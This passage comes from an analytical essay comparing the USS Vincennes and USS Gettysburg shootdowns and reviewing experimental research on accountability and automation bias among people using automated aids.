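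Rogers could not easily check whether the aircraft was climbing, because the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. He would have had to read the altitude on a small console and compare it with a later reading. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this weakness dated from the system's design in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. He wanted the display to show how fast altitude was changing and, by his own account, ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy's review of the written software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours.

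The engineer was recalling an argument he lost, so his account is not neutral, but others saw similar problems at the time. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Ding also cites a General Accounting Office report on the Navy's testing of Aegis. Its investigators found that crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the attacks in advance. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the investigators had finished their interviews in March 1988, so hindsight does not explain the criticism. Fogarty and Crowe say that Aegis performed as designed, but that leaves open whether the design suited a captain with a few minutes to decide.

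It remains unclear why the tactical information coordinator reported a dive. Drawing on two Navy medical officers, Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, stress led him to interpret new information as part of an attack. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have misread his console, or might have read out the falling range and had listeners mistake it for altitude. Three other people supported the report of a dive, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

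Ding describes another possibility, which Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed later. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis may then have automatically switched the airliner to 4131, a number the nearby frigate USS Sides had entered, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who still asked for 4474 would have seen an aircraft that really was descending. Ding argues that the system should have alerted operators to the change.

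Fogarty concluded that there had been no crossover between tracks. His evidence was that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, which doesn't rule out someone looking up 4474. His timeline shows that one operator did so for five seconds at 10:22 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded the airliner at about 385. The similarity suggests that the reported speed may have come from the distant aircraft. The altitude in the ship's report, 7,800 feet, fits that explanation less well, and Fogarty matched one operator's memory of that figure to the airliner as it fell after the hit. The tapes can't settle the matter because they did not preserve what Rogers and his adviser called up on their consoles.

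These explanations are compatible. A man who expects an attack can more easily misread a bare number, and a better display would have made that mistake less likely. The error was avoidable in easier conditions. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew took it for a commercial flight. But his ship was 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats, and he could see that the aircraft would not pass close to it.

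Rogers's superiors disagreed about whether the false report of a dive mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because other signs already pointed to a threat and an attacker could have struck from the airliner's true altitude. He also thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label. Crowe's argument supports Rogers, but much of what Crowe counted against the aircraft was true of an ordinary flight: it had left a shared airport, it was flying towards the ship along its route, and its pilot did not answer warnings. If those signs and the gunboat battle were enough, accurate reports from the crew might not have saved the airliner.

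### Who the Navy disciplined

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist agreed about Rogers but not about the adviser, who had passed on reports that the aircraft was diving as fact without checking a console in front of him that would have shown it climbing. On 5 August, Crist issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the officer the Pentagon faulted for this as Commander Lustig.

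The letter remained in force for two weeks. Crowe argued that the adviser's conduct was not culpable. He also argued that such a letter should be a private lesson with no effect on a career, and that publicity had made this impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said on 19 August that it should be withdrawn. The public record shows no lasting censure, even a private one, of anyone on the Vincennes. However, another item in Crist's list of actions is blanked out in the released copy of his endorsement, so the letter may not have been his only step.

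On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan said in a statement that it appeared to have happened in "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library 1988). Fogarty's team reached Bahrain two days later. The investigators worked for a chain of command whose head had already publicly defended the ship, though this doesn't prove that anyone steered the investigation.

The Navy's rule makes a captain absolutely responsible, but it does not require punishment for every fatal mistake. The Navy therefore arguably applied the rule by making Rogers account for what he did. Fogarty named him a party to the investigation, held a week of formal hearings and compared the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes. He then judged Rogers by what Rogers knew when he fired, not by the number of dead. This standard is defensible because Rogers had under four minutes to decide.

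The reasoning that cleared Rogers fits the regulation less well. Crowe rightly wrote that a captain in battle can't double-check every report and must rely on subordinates. Under the regulation, delegation does not relieve the captain of responsibility, but Fogarty and Crowe excused Rogers because he had relied on his adviser and the rest of the team. The adviser had relied on petty officers, and Fogarty put their errors down largely to stress. Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but together they left no one in the Navy to blame for 290 deaths.

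Crist's censure would not have fixed the adviser's overloaded post. The adviser could have checked the altitude, but Captain Rogers's reorganisation had given him too many jobs. Crist criticised the adviser rather than Rogers because he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the reorganisation's effect.

Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, which had let an airliner take off towards a gunfight that, in his view, Iranian boats had started. Ding writes that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters at the time, though its crew claimed in radio warnings to be in international waters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the US government apologised and told Iran that it would offer compensation to the victims' families.

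The outcome is nearly the reverse of the Patriot case, in which an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer the Army had taught to trust the machine. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how each service usually behaves. But a Navy captain who read the Vincennes file would learn that his superiors would probably support him if he fired in honest defence of his ship, even if his crew's reports were wrong.

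Fogarty focused mostly on preventing a repeat. He wanted the IFF box's range gate to follow the selected track and the large screens to have an option to show altitude. He told Rogers to strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and stop using the adviser as a radio talker. He also recommended that crews train with airliner traffic, for instance by flying some target drones on commercial routes with civilian IFF codes.

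## The USS Gettysburg in 2024, under the same Navy rule

In December 2024, thirty-six years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, misidentified two F/A-18F Super Hornets and fired missiles at them. The jets belonged to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was protecting in the Red Sea. Nobody died, but one missile destroyed a jet moments after its two aviators ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

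The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Air Force Times, it runs to 152 pages, and Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw it. The investigators blamed the captain most, but they also faulted his crew and the staff of the ship's own strike group.

### A cruiser that had hardly worked with its carrier

The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was the air and missile defence commander for the whole strike group, but a different commander, aboard the carrier, controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026) calls this split a small but crucial disconnect, because ships and fighters were defending the same airspace and each had to know what the other was doing.

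The two ships had little practice working together. They spent nearly 60 percent of their time under way apart. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's finding that the cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). One strike group official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

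The Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the carrier launched the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strike, and aviators could not recall anyone representing the air defence commander at the rehearsal. Shukla reports that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the fighters' defensive plan and the ranges at which ships and fighters would hand targets to each other. The investigators found that the watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond.

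### Faults that the new watch did not know about

The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, mainly IFF in its encrypted Mode 5 and Link 16, a data link over which friendly aircraft automatically report their position and identity. The table shows what happened to each source of information, according to Air Force Times, TWZ, The Aviationist and Shukla.

| Source of information | What it should have provided | What happened |
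|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted reply from each friendly jet | Intermittent failures for weeks |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its identity and position | Out for about three hours that evening; a fault in the identity reports remained |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Radar data shared among ships and aircraft | Known problems since the start of the deployment |
| The cruiser's radar | A continuous track of each jet | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
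| E-2D radar aircraft | A view from above | Radar problems |
| The flight plan | When and where jets would return | The crew had only part of it |

The Link 16 outage had a limited role because it ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired. The link failed at about 18:00 GMT and came back just after 21:00. But the link had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigators listed the fault in its identity reports among the ship's deficiencies.

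The IFF trouble was worse and should have been no surprise. Shukla, citing the ship's log, reports an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the system failed and was reset five times, and the ship did not report this up the chain of command. Shukla's article misdates the investigation's release and places the shootdown in Operation Rough Rider, which began months later, but the constant failures it describes match what several of the crew told investigators.

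The strike group's standing orders required every US unit to have fully working IFF. Shukla concludes that the ship broke them by not reporting its failures. He also quotes the Navy's definition of an equipment "casualty", which covers only faults that a crew can't correct within 48 hours. A fault that cleared after each reset would not meet that definition however often it returned, which may be one reason the failures were logged but not reported further. Requiring perfect equipment can also make a crew reluctant to admit that theirs is faulty, though there is no public evidence that this happened on the Gettysburg.

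Shortly before the shootdown, a new watch took over in the combat information center. The ship had repeatedly recorded the IFF malfunction, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators, who now had to interpret a missing reply, did not know about it.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The Houthis answered the strike sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the carrier strike group's ships and aircraft spent several hours defending against cruise missiles and attack drones. The carrier reassigned some strike jets and tankers to help. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

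By 23:00 GMT most of the aircraft had landed. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all of them had, but some fighters and tankers were still flying. At 23:23 (almost 2:30 a.m. on 22 December in the Red Sea), according to Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected two incoming tracks. The ship's displays showed them as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. About a minute later the cruiser announced by radio that it was engaging the first track and fired. It fired at the second roughly 40 seconds later.

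The first jet, a tanker, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners and was about to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

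In early 2025, Station HYPO published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. Eyer writes that the group was under an air warning so serious that the defending ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, the crew did not need evidence that a track was hostile, and a friendly jet became a target as soon as the ship failed to recognise it. Every fault in the table made that failure more likely.

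Eyer also writes that, as a safeguard, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. According to Eyer, software faults sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity reports and electronic warfare reports, and nobody had told the crew about them. He says that one operator received a friendly reply from the jet and another recognised its radar emissions, but the second apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

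Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its report. Navy officers later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. This does not show that the Navy knew of the fault beforehand and kept it from the crew. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems inconsistent with its own description of the failed IFF and with the investigators' finding that the ship's systems were deficient.

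### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

The strike group operated under "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. The admiral's staff therefore had much the same role towards Hodges that an operator has towards a weapon in automatic mode, because the engagement went ahead if they said nothing.

They said nothing for almost five minutes. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, still gave no order to hold or cease fire. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier announced that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

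Most of that delay did not affect the two jets, because the cruiser had launched both missiles within about the first minute. The delay mattered more for the third jet, which the cruiser was tracking while the staff still had not ordered the ship to stop. The investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Forty seconds was little time to do that, but the carrier's controllers were already guiding the first jet in to land, so the admiral's ship had the information that the Gettysburg lacked.

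### What the captain should have known

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", but five other outlets print "reasonable". The investigators also wrote that the shootdown "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". They found that Hodges had lost track of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and that his team could not help him recover.

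The investigators' criticism of the team was nearly as strong. Task & Purpose quotes a finding that watch-standers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a senior officer may be wrong. The investigators also blamed the lack of joint training and said that physical and psychological strain may have made the crew less aware of what was happening. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, backup and cohesion, not the captain's decision or the faulty equipment.

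The Navy held Hodges to a stricter standard than it had held Rogers. Fogarty judged Rogers by what he knew when he fired and excused him because his team had misinformed him. Hakimzadeh judged Hodges's decision by all the information available to him, including information he had failed to take in. He also found that Hodges had been able to understand and reduce the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's limited skill.

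The Navy had good reason to judge Hodges more severely than Rogers. Rogers had under four minutes and no warning that his IFF operator would misread a reply. Hodges's ship had been logging IFF failures for at least a week, so he could have told every watch to treat a missing reply as weak evidence. A less charitable explanation is that the Navy judges a captain more severely for losing a Navy jet than for killing 290 people on a foreign airliner, but two cases so far apart in time aren't enough to confirm that or rule it out.

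The finding against Hodges is harder to defend if Eyer is right about the hidden software faults, because a captain can allow for a fault in his log but not for a delayed message he has no reason to suspect. Hodges's general duty to know the state of his equipment still applies, because the ship had enough visible trouble to justify caution even if he didn't know the cause.

### Why the rule did not make the crew check

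Hodges served under the same rule of absolute responsibility as Rogers, but his crew still relied on their equipment. The investigators described the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working as "expectation and false belief," according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The boards said something similar about the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had taught to trust the machine.

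The crew erred by treating the absence of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft rather than about their own equipment. This was a less obvious form of reliance than accepting a computer's recommendation, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Aegis advised them to fire. The accounts also do not make clear whether a person or the software first labelled the jets "unknown".

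Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF system misses the reply of one friendly jet in 100, while a faulty one misses half of them. An enemy missile never replies. Silence is therefore 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet with the working system, but only twice as likely with the faulty one. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as near-proof that a track is a missile. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made the error worse, because friendly jets were the only innocent explanation for the tracks.

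Making the captain answerable did not help with any of this. A person who believes the equipment works has no particular reason to test it, however much he has to lose if he is wrong. The rule can motivate an officer to act on doubts he already has, as it may have when Hodges queried the reassignment of the strike jets. But it gave the new watch no way to learn about the IFF log, and it did not replace the eight days of group exercises the Navy had cancelled. The rule also made Hodges answerable if he failed to stop a real cruise missile, and the group had been fighting those off for hours.

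The Gettysburg case supports the conclusion that a crew working under this rule can still fail to check, even when its own log contains warnings of a fault. But one shootdown can't show that the rule has no effect on checking. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times between October 2023 and December 2024, and the public record doesn't show how often a captain held fire because he would have to answer for the shot.

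### Who answered

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Several reports say that the Navy "relieved" him, a word the Navy uses for any handover of command, not only a dismissal. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) says that Captain John Lucas relieved Hodges. It does not praise anyone's performance in the Red Sea or mention the lost jet. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that Navy officials said the change was on schedule. Hodges had commanded the ship since February 2023, and The Washington Times describes two years as a standard tour.

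The Navy therefore does not call Hodges's departure a dismissal for cause. When it dismissed the Truman's captain after the carrier hit a merchant ship in February 2025, it announced that it had relieved him "due to a loss of confidence in his ability to command". It has said nothing like that about Hodges. Eyer, who also notes that the Navy did not fire Hodges, predicted that his career was over anyway.

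The Navy has not disclosed what penalties, if any, it imposed. The accountability actions are blacked out in the released report, and a senior Navy official told reporters, "I don’t feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the same official as saying that the Navy had acted against all the operators involved. The possible measures ranged from making someone requalify for a watch position to proceedings under military law, but the official did not say which operators received which measures.

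Secrecy weakens any lesson the penalties might teach, because other crews can't adjust to consequences they never hear about. Hakimzadeh recommended giving the report to dozens of Navy units, so sailors may know more than the public does. But the aviators' reaction suggests the Navy had a problem well before the report was published. Accounts of the ejection appeared on social media, and investigators traced the leak to aircrew who were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

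One senior officer, fleet commander Vice Admiral George Wikoff, publicly accepted fault. He wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group from its equipment and level of skill. He thought a better assessment would have encouraged a questioning attitude and more effective backup. His admission places fault higher in the chain of command than anything the Navy published about the Vincennes. It is not public whether the admission had any consequences for him.

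Eyer had feared the opposite outcome. He recalled that staff officers in the 2000s called a commander "the sacrificial captain" if the Navy blamed him so that nobody would ask about wider failures. The Gettysburg investigation also covered wider failures, in training, equipment and the strike group's staff, but its harshest published judgement was of the captain.

### Repairs, retraining and tighter control

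Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including faults in the IFF software. An officer said the Navy was still working on the rest. More than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so other captains may have been relying on the same faulty software. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives through its surface warfare development centre, though officials have said little publicly about what these involve.

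Shukla, still working from the redacted report in August 2026, recommends more realistic group training and a single authority over fighters and ship-launched missiles. He also argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that the strike group should have tightened control once it knew of faults in its systems. By his own account, however, the strike group did not know about the cruiser's IFF failures. Tighter control also takes more time, as it did when the Air Force took the decision to fire away from Patriot crews in 2003.

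## Experiments on making people answer for automated decisions

The shootdowns can't show the effect of accountability alone, because so much else differed between the two services. Psychologists can come closer in a laboratory by giving everyone the same task and the same imperfect machine and changing only what each person must answer for.

### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2000, in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Skitka describes the task in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research programme.

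Each participant sat alone at a screen divided into four parts. In one part they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. If they missed a gauge change, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. In the last part, the aid announced these events and recommended what to do.

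The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters warned participants that the aid could fail and told them the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who saw a conflict had good reason to ignore the aid.

Skitka's report gives results for 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it shows how people behave when nobody has asked them to answer for anything in particular.

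| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved overall performance, which is the usual argument for automation. But students who had it missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

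On average, these students guessed that the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable. They still relied on it heavily, so warning people that a machine makes mistakes may do little to make them check it, even if they believe the warning.

The 2000 experiment added accountability to this task. Some participants were held accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or a narrower part of the task, and others were not held accountable at all. Those who answered for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. In a master's thesis that reviews this research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) writes that errors of omission and commission both fell.

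The results therefore depended on what people had to answer for as well as whether they had to answer at all. One plausible reason is that people put more effort into the tasks they expect to be questioned about. A student who expected questions only about the joystick would have had good reason to concentrate on it and leave the gauges to the aid. Patriot crews in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles, and a crew that expects questions mainly about missiles it let through has a similar reason to leave identification to the computer.

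### Professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation bias* (1998) that assigned accountability did not have the same effect on professionals. They had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. The researchers varied how far the pilots would have to account for themselves, but this made no significant difference to performance.

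When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation did better. The researchers had not created this difference in accountability. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported that, among both students and commercial pilots, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors. The two papers probably describe the same pilots, so the later one is not a separate confirmation.

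The evidence is too weak to conclude that felt responsibility works but imposed responsibility doesn't. The experimenters did not choose which pilots would feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check their instruments and say that they feel responsible, in which case the feeling might not cause the checking. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't prove there was no effect, since an experiment with too few pilots could miss a modest one.

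The experimenter's demand may also have added little to the accountability the pilots already had. An airline pilot answers to an employer and a regulator, and usually dies with the passengers if the aircraft crashes. A student taking part for course credit has almost nothing at stake, so the same demand can make more of a difference.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some pilots did not report feeling accountable in the way that went with better performance. The 1996 paper refers to accountability for "strategies of interaction with the automation", which is more specific than accountability for a safe flight. This suggests that a pilot could feel fully responsible for the passengers without feeling accountable for checking the computer.

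The captain of the Gettysburg likewise knew that he answered for his ship, but his new watch did not know about the IFF failures. If the results from pilots carry over to warships, reminding captains of the general rule would probably change little, because they already know it. Crews would need to regard checking the equipment as part of what they answer for, and an order alone may not achieve that.

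### Who is asking, and when

Researchers have studied accountability much more outside automation. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), covers a wide range of judgements and choices. Wilkins summarises their finding that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided, and when they did not know the views of the person they would answer to.

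The explanation is that people look for the easiest way to satisfy whoever will question them. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) makes three predictions. People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, will tend to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know the audience's view, they can't simply adopt it, so they try to anticipate objections and think more flexibly. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they will spend their effort defending it.

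Armed forces rarely meet these conditions. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience, such as a manager. A military crew knows even more, because its superiors have written their views into doctrine and drilled the crew in it. Patriot crews knew that the Army wanted them to engage early. Captains in the Persian Gulf in 1988 knew that their superiors did not want another ship hit as the Stark had been. By this reasoning, more accountability would have pushed both the crews and the captains towards firing.

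Timing is also a problem, because investigators question the crew after the shot, when the crew has a decision to defend. The prospect of an inquiry can affect people beforehand, but only if they think about how they would explain themselves while they can still change their minds. In one of Tetlock's experiments, as Wilkins describes it, accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received. That habit would help on a ship where an early report of an F-14 has already spread through the control room.

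An accountability researcher wrote in Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." The researcher added that the helpful forms require an audience that people respect and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Even well-timed accountability can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger showed in *Accountability* (1989) that it can strengthen the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. Accountable people try to consider everything, including what is irrelevant. An operator with a valid friendly reply on the screen might become less sure of it after considering details that have no bearing on the aircraft's identity.

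Accountability can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of people working in advertising, found that accountable participants were more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were right. In air defence, a captain who sounds certain can discourage a sailor who has doubts from raising them.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

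Outcome accountability means answering for how a decision turned out, and process accountability means answering for how one made it. Suppose an officer checks every available source, finds no sign that a track is friendly, fires, and hits an allied jet with a dead transponder. The officer has failed on outcome but may have done everything right on process. An officer who fires on a guess and happens to hit a missile has succeeded on outcome but failed on process.

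Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list several benefits. People who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly and stayed more alert. Their probability estimates were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 80 percent likely came closer to happening 80 percent of the time. They were also less likely to keep putting resources into a failing plan just because they had already spent a lot on it.

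Researchers have proposed two main reasons. The first is that people who will be judged on results may become so anxious that their thinking turns rigid, whereas people judged on their reasoning know that a defensible method will protect them. The second is that asking people to explain their method directs their attention to it, while telling them to be right gives them no guidance on how to do so.

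Outcome accountability can produce defensive choices for the same reasons. A person who expects punishment for a bad result has a motive to stick to an earlier decision or to choose the error that would bring less blame. For an air defence crew, which error that is depends on what the service punishes. Holding fire may be safest for their careers after a friendly-fire scandal, but shooting may be safer after a missile gets through.

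People who must answer for accuracy may also reject good advice. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which participants received a rule for making predictions, and those who had to answer for accuracy were less likely to use it. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage people to look for better strategies. But if the rule is better than the person's own judgement, as a computer's classification often is, the same behaviour is close to algorithm aversion.

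Patil and colleagues themselves explain a serious weakness in the case for process accountability. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what the evaluators considered a good process, so they had to find reasons that would satisfy almost anyone. Real organisations tell their staff which procedures to follow, so people can protect themselves by following even a bad procedure, and process accountability turns into conformity.

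The Tornado shootdown is a good example of this worry. The crew had followed the Army's procedures, and the firing doctrine was one of the causes of the deaths. Stricter process accountability based on those procedures would have rewarded the crew for doing the same thing again.

Patil and colleagues also question whether the experiments made a fair comparison. Participants who answered for process were often interviewed about their thinking, which treats a person as worth listening to, while many who answered for outcomes only received a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from respectful treatment. Small changes in wording can matter too, such as asking people to help an evaluator understand their view instead of telling them to defend it. Military investigators will struggle to convey that they only want to understand, because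 their inquiry can end careers.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes the largest experiment in this group, a ten-month forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for process, outcomes, both or neither. Together, the three accountable groups outperformed the group that answered for neither. People who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time.

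The growing gap suggests that outcome accountability works better when people can learn from results. Forecasters in a long tournament make many predictions and find out whether they were right, but Patriot crews in Iraq had almost no such feedback. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence for outcome accountability in simulator training than in combat, because instructors can run many simulated engagements and tell crews after each one whether they were right.

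In the tournament, process accountability led forecasters to share knowledge more effectively than outcome accountability did, which improved the accuracy of people who observed them. A ship's combat information center depends on that kind of sharing. Forecasters who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and they shared knowledge better than those who answered for outcome alone, so the combination looks more promising for a crew than either alone.

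### Automation and AI since 2000

For many years, few experiments varied people's accountability when using automated systems. Wilkins found only two earlier ones, the 2000 study and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss, and wrote that accountability had reduced errors in both. Wilkins did not count the pilot study, so the published record was less encouraging than the thesis suggested.

Wilkins then ran a small experiment in which 40 people played a simulation alongside an automated partner, with no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half had heard that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources participants shared, the player's score, and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

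This is nearly the reverse of the pilot result, because an announcement changed what people did but not what they reported about themselves. The evidence is weak, since some differences can arise by chance with eleven measures, and people who think nobody is recording their performance may not try very hard. The question about being prepared to justify a decision may also be a poor measure of feeling accountable.

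Recent research on AI mostly bears on accountability indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, says the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, among other things. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort, but it doesn't show whether having to answer for mistakes would offset that effect.

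*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks suited to their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may have arisen because participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

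If so, holding people accountable should help, which agrees with the 2000 result for students. But the experts had more knowledge as well as more at stake, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two. A service deciding between stricter discipline and longer training would most want that comparison.

Other researchers study how observers assign blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed advice from a human or an AI system. They shifted slightly more responsibility onto human advisers than onto AI ones, but they punished people who followed human advice no less than those who followed AI advice. The experiment did not test whether the prospect of blame makes people more careful. None of this recent work confirms or overturns the older experiments on accountability, because none of it varies the decision-maker's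 accountability independently of other factors.

### How far a simulator is from a combat crew

The students in Skitka's report worked alone for a little over an hour, in eight sessions, and the aid made an error in about one of every eight events. The mistakes they caught were regular reminders to check the aid, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A missile crew may go weeks without an error it can recognise, so it would have even less to prompt it to check.

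Time pressure and divided attention are more realistic. Students had ten seconds to respond to the gauges while steering with the joystick, and Captain Rogers had under four minutes while fighting gunboats. But nobody in the simulator would die if a student wrongly ignored the aid. A crew that rejects a real missile warning can lose its ship, so it has a strong reason to fire even when it is told to be sceptical.

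It is unclear whether accountability would have more or less effect in combat, where the stakes are higher, than in the laboratory. Soldiers under threat already have a strong reason to get the answer right, so a further demand for accountability may add as little for them as it did for the pilots. But the laboratory participants faced only an interview with a psychologist, while soldiers could face a court-martial. A threat to someone's career might have a larger effect, though it could as easily produce rigid thinking as careful checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to a military population by testing West Point cadets, but it mainly compares them with the general public.

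Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments are short. This matters for crews who stand watch for months. Students in an experiment can stay vigilant for an afternoon because they expect an interview, but a sailor on a long deployment may have stood hundreds of quiet watches since anyone last asked for an explanation.

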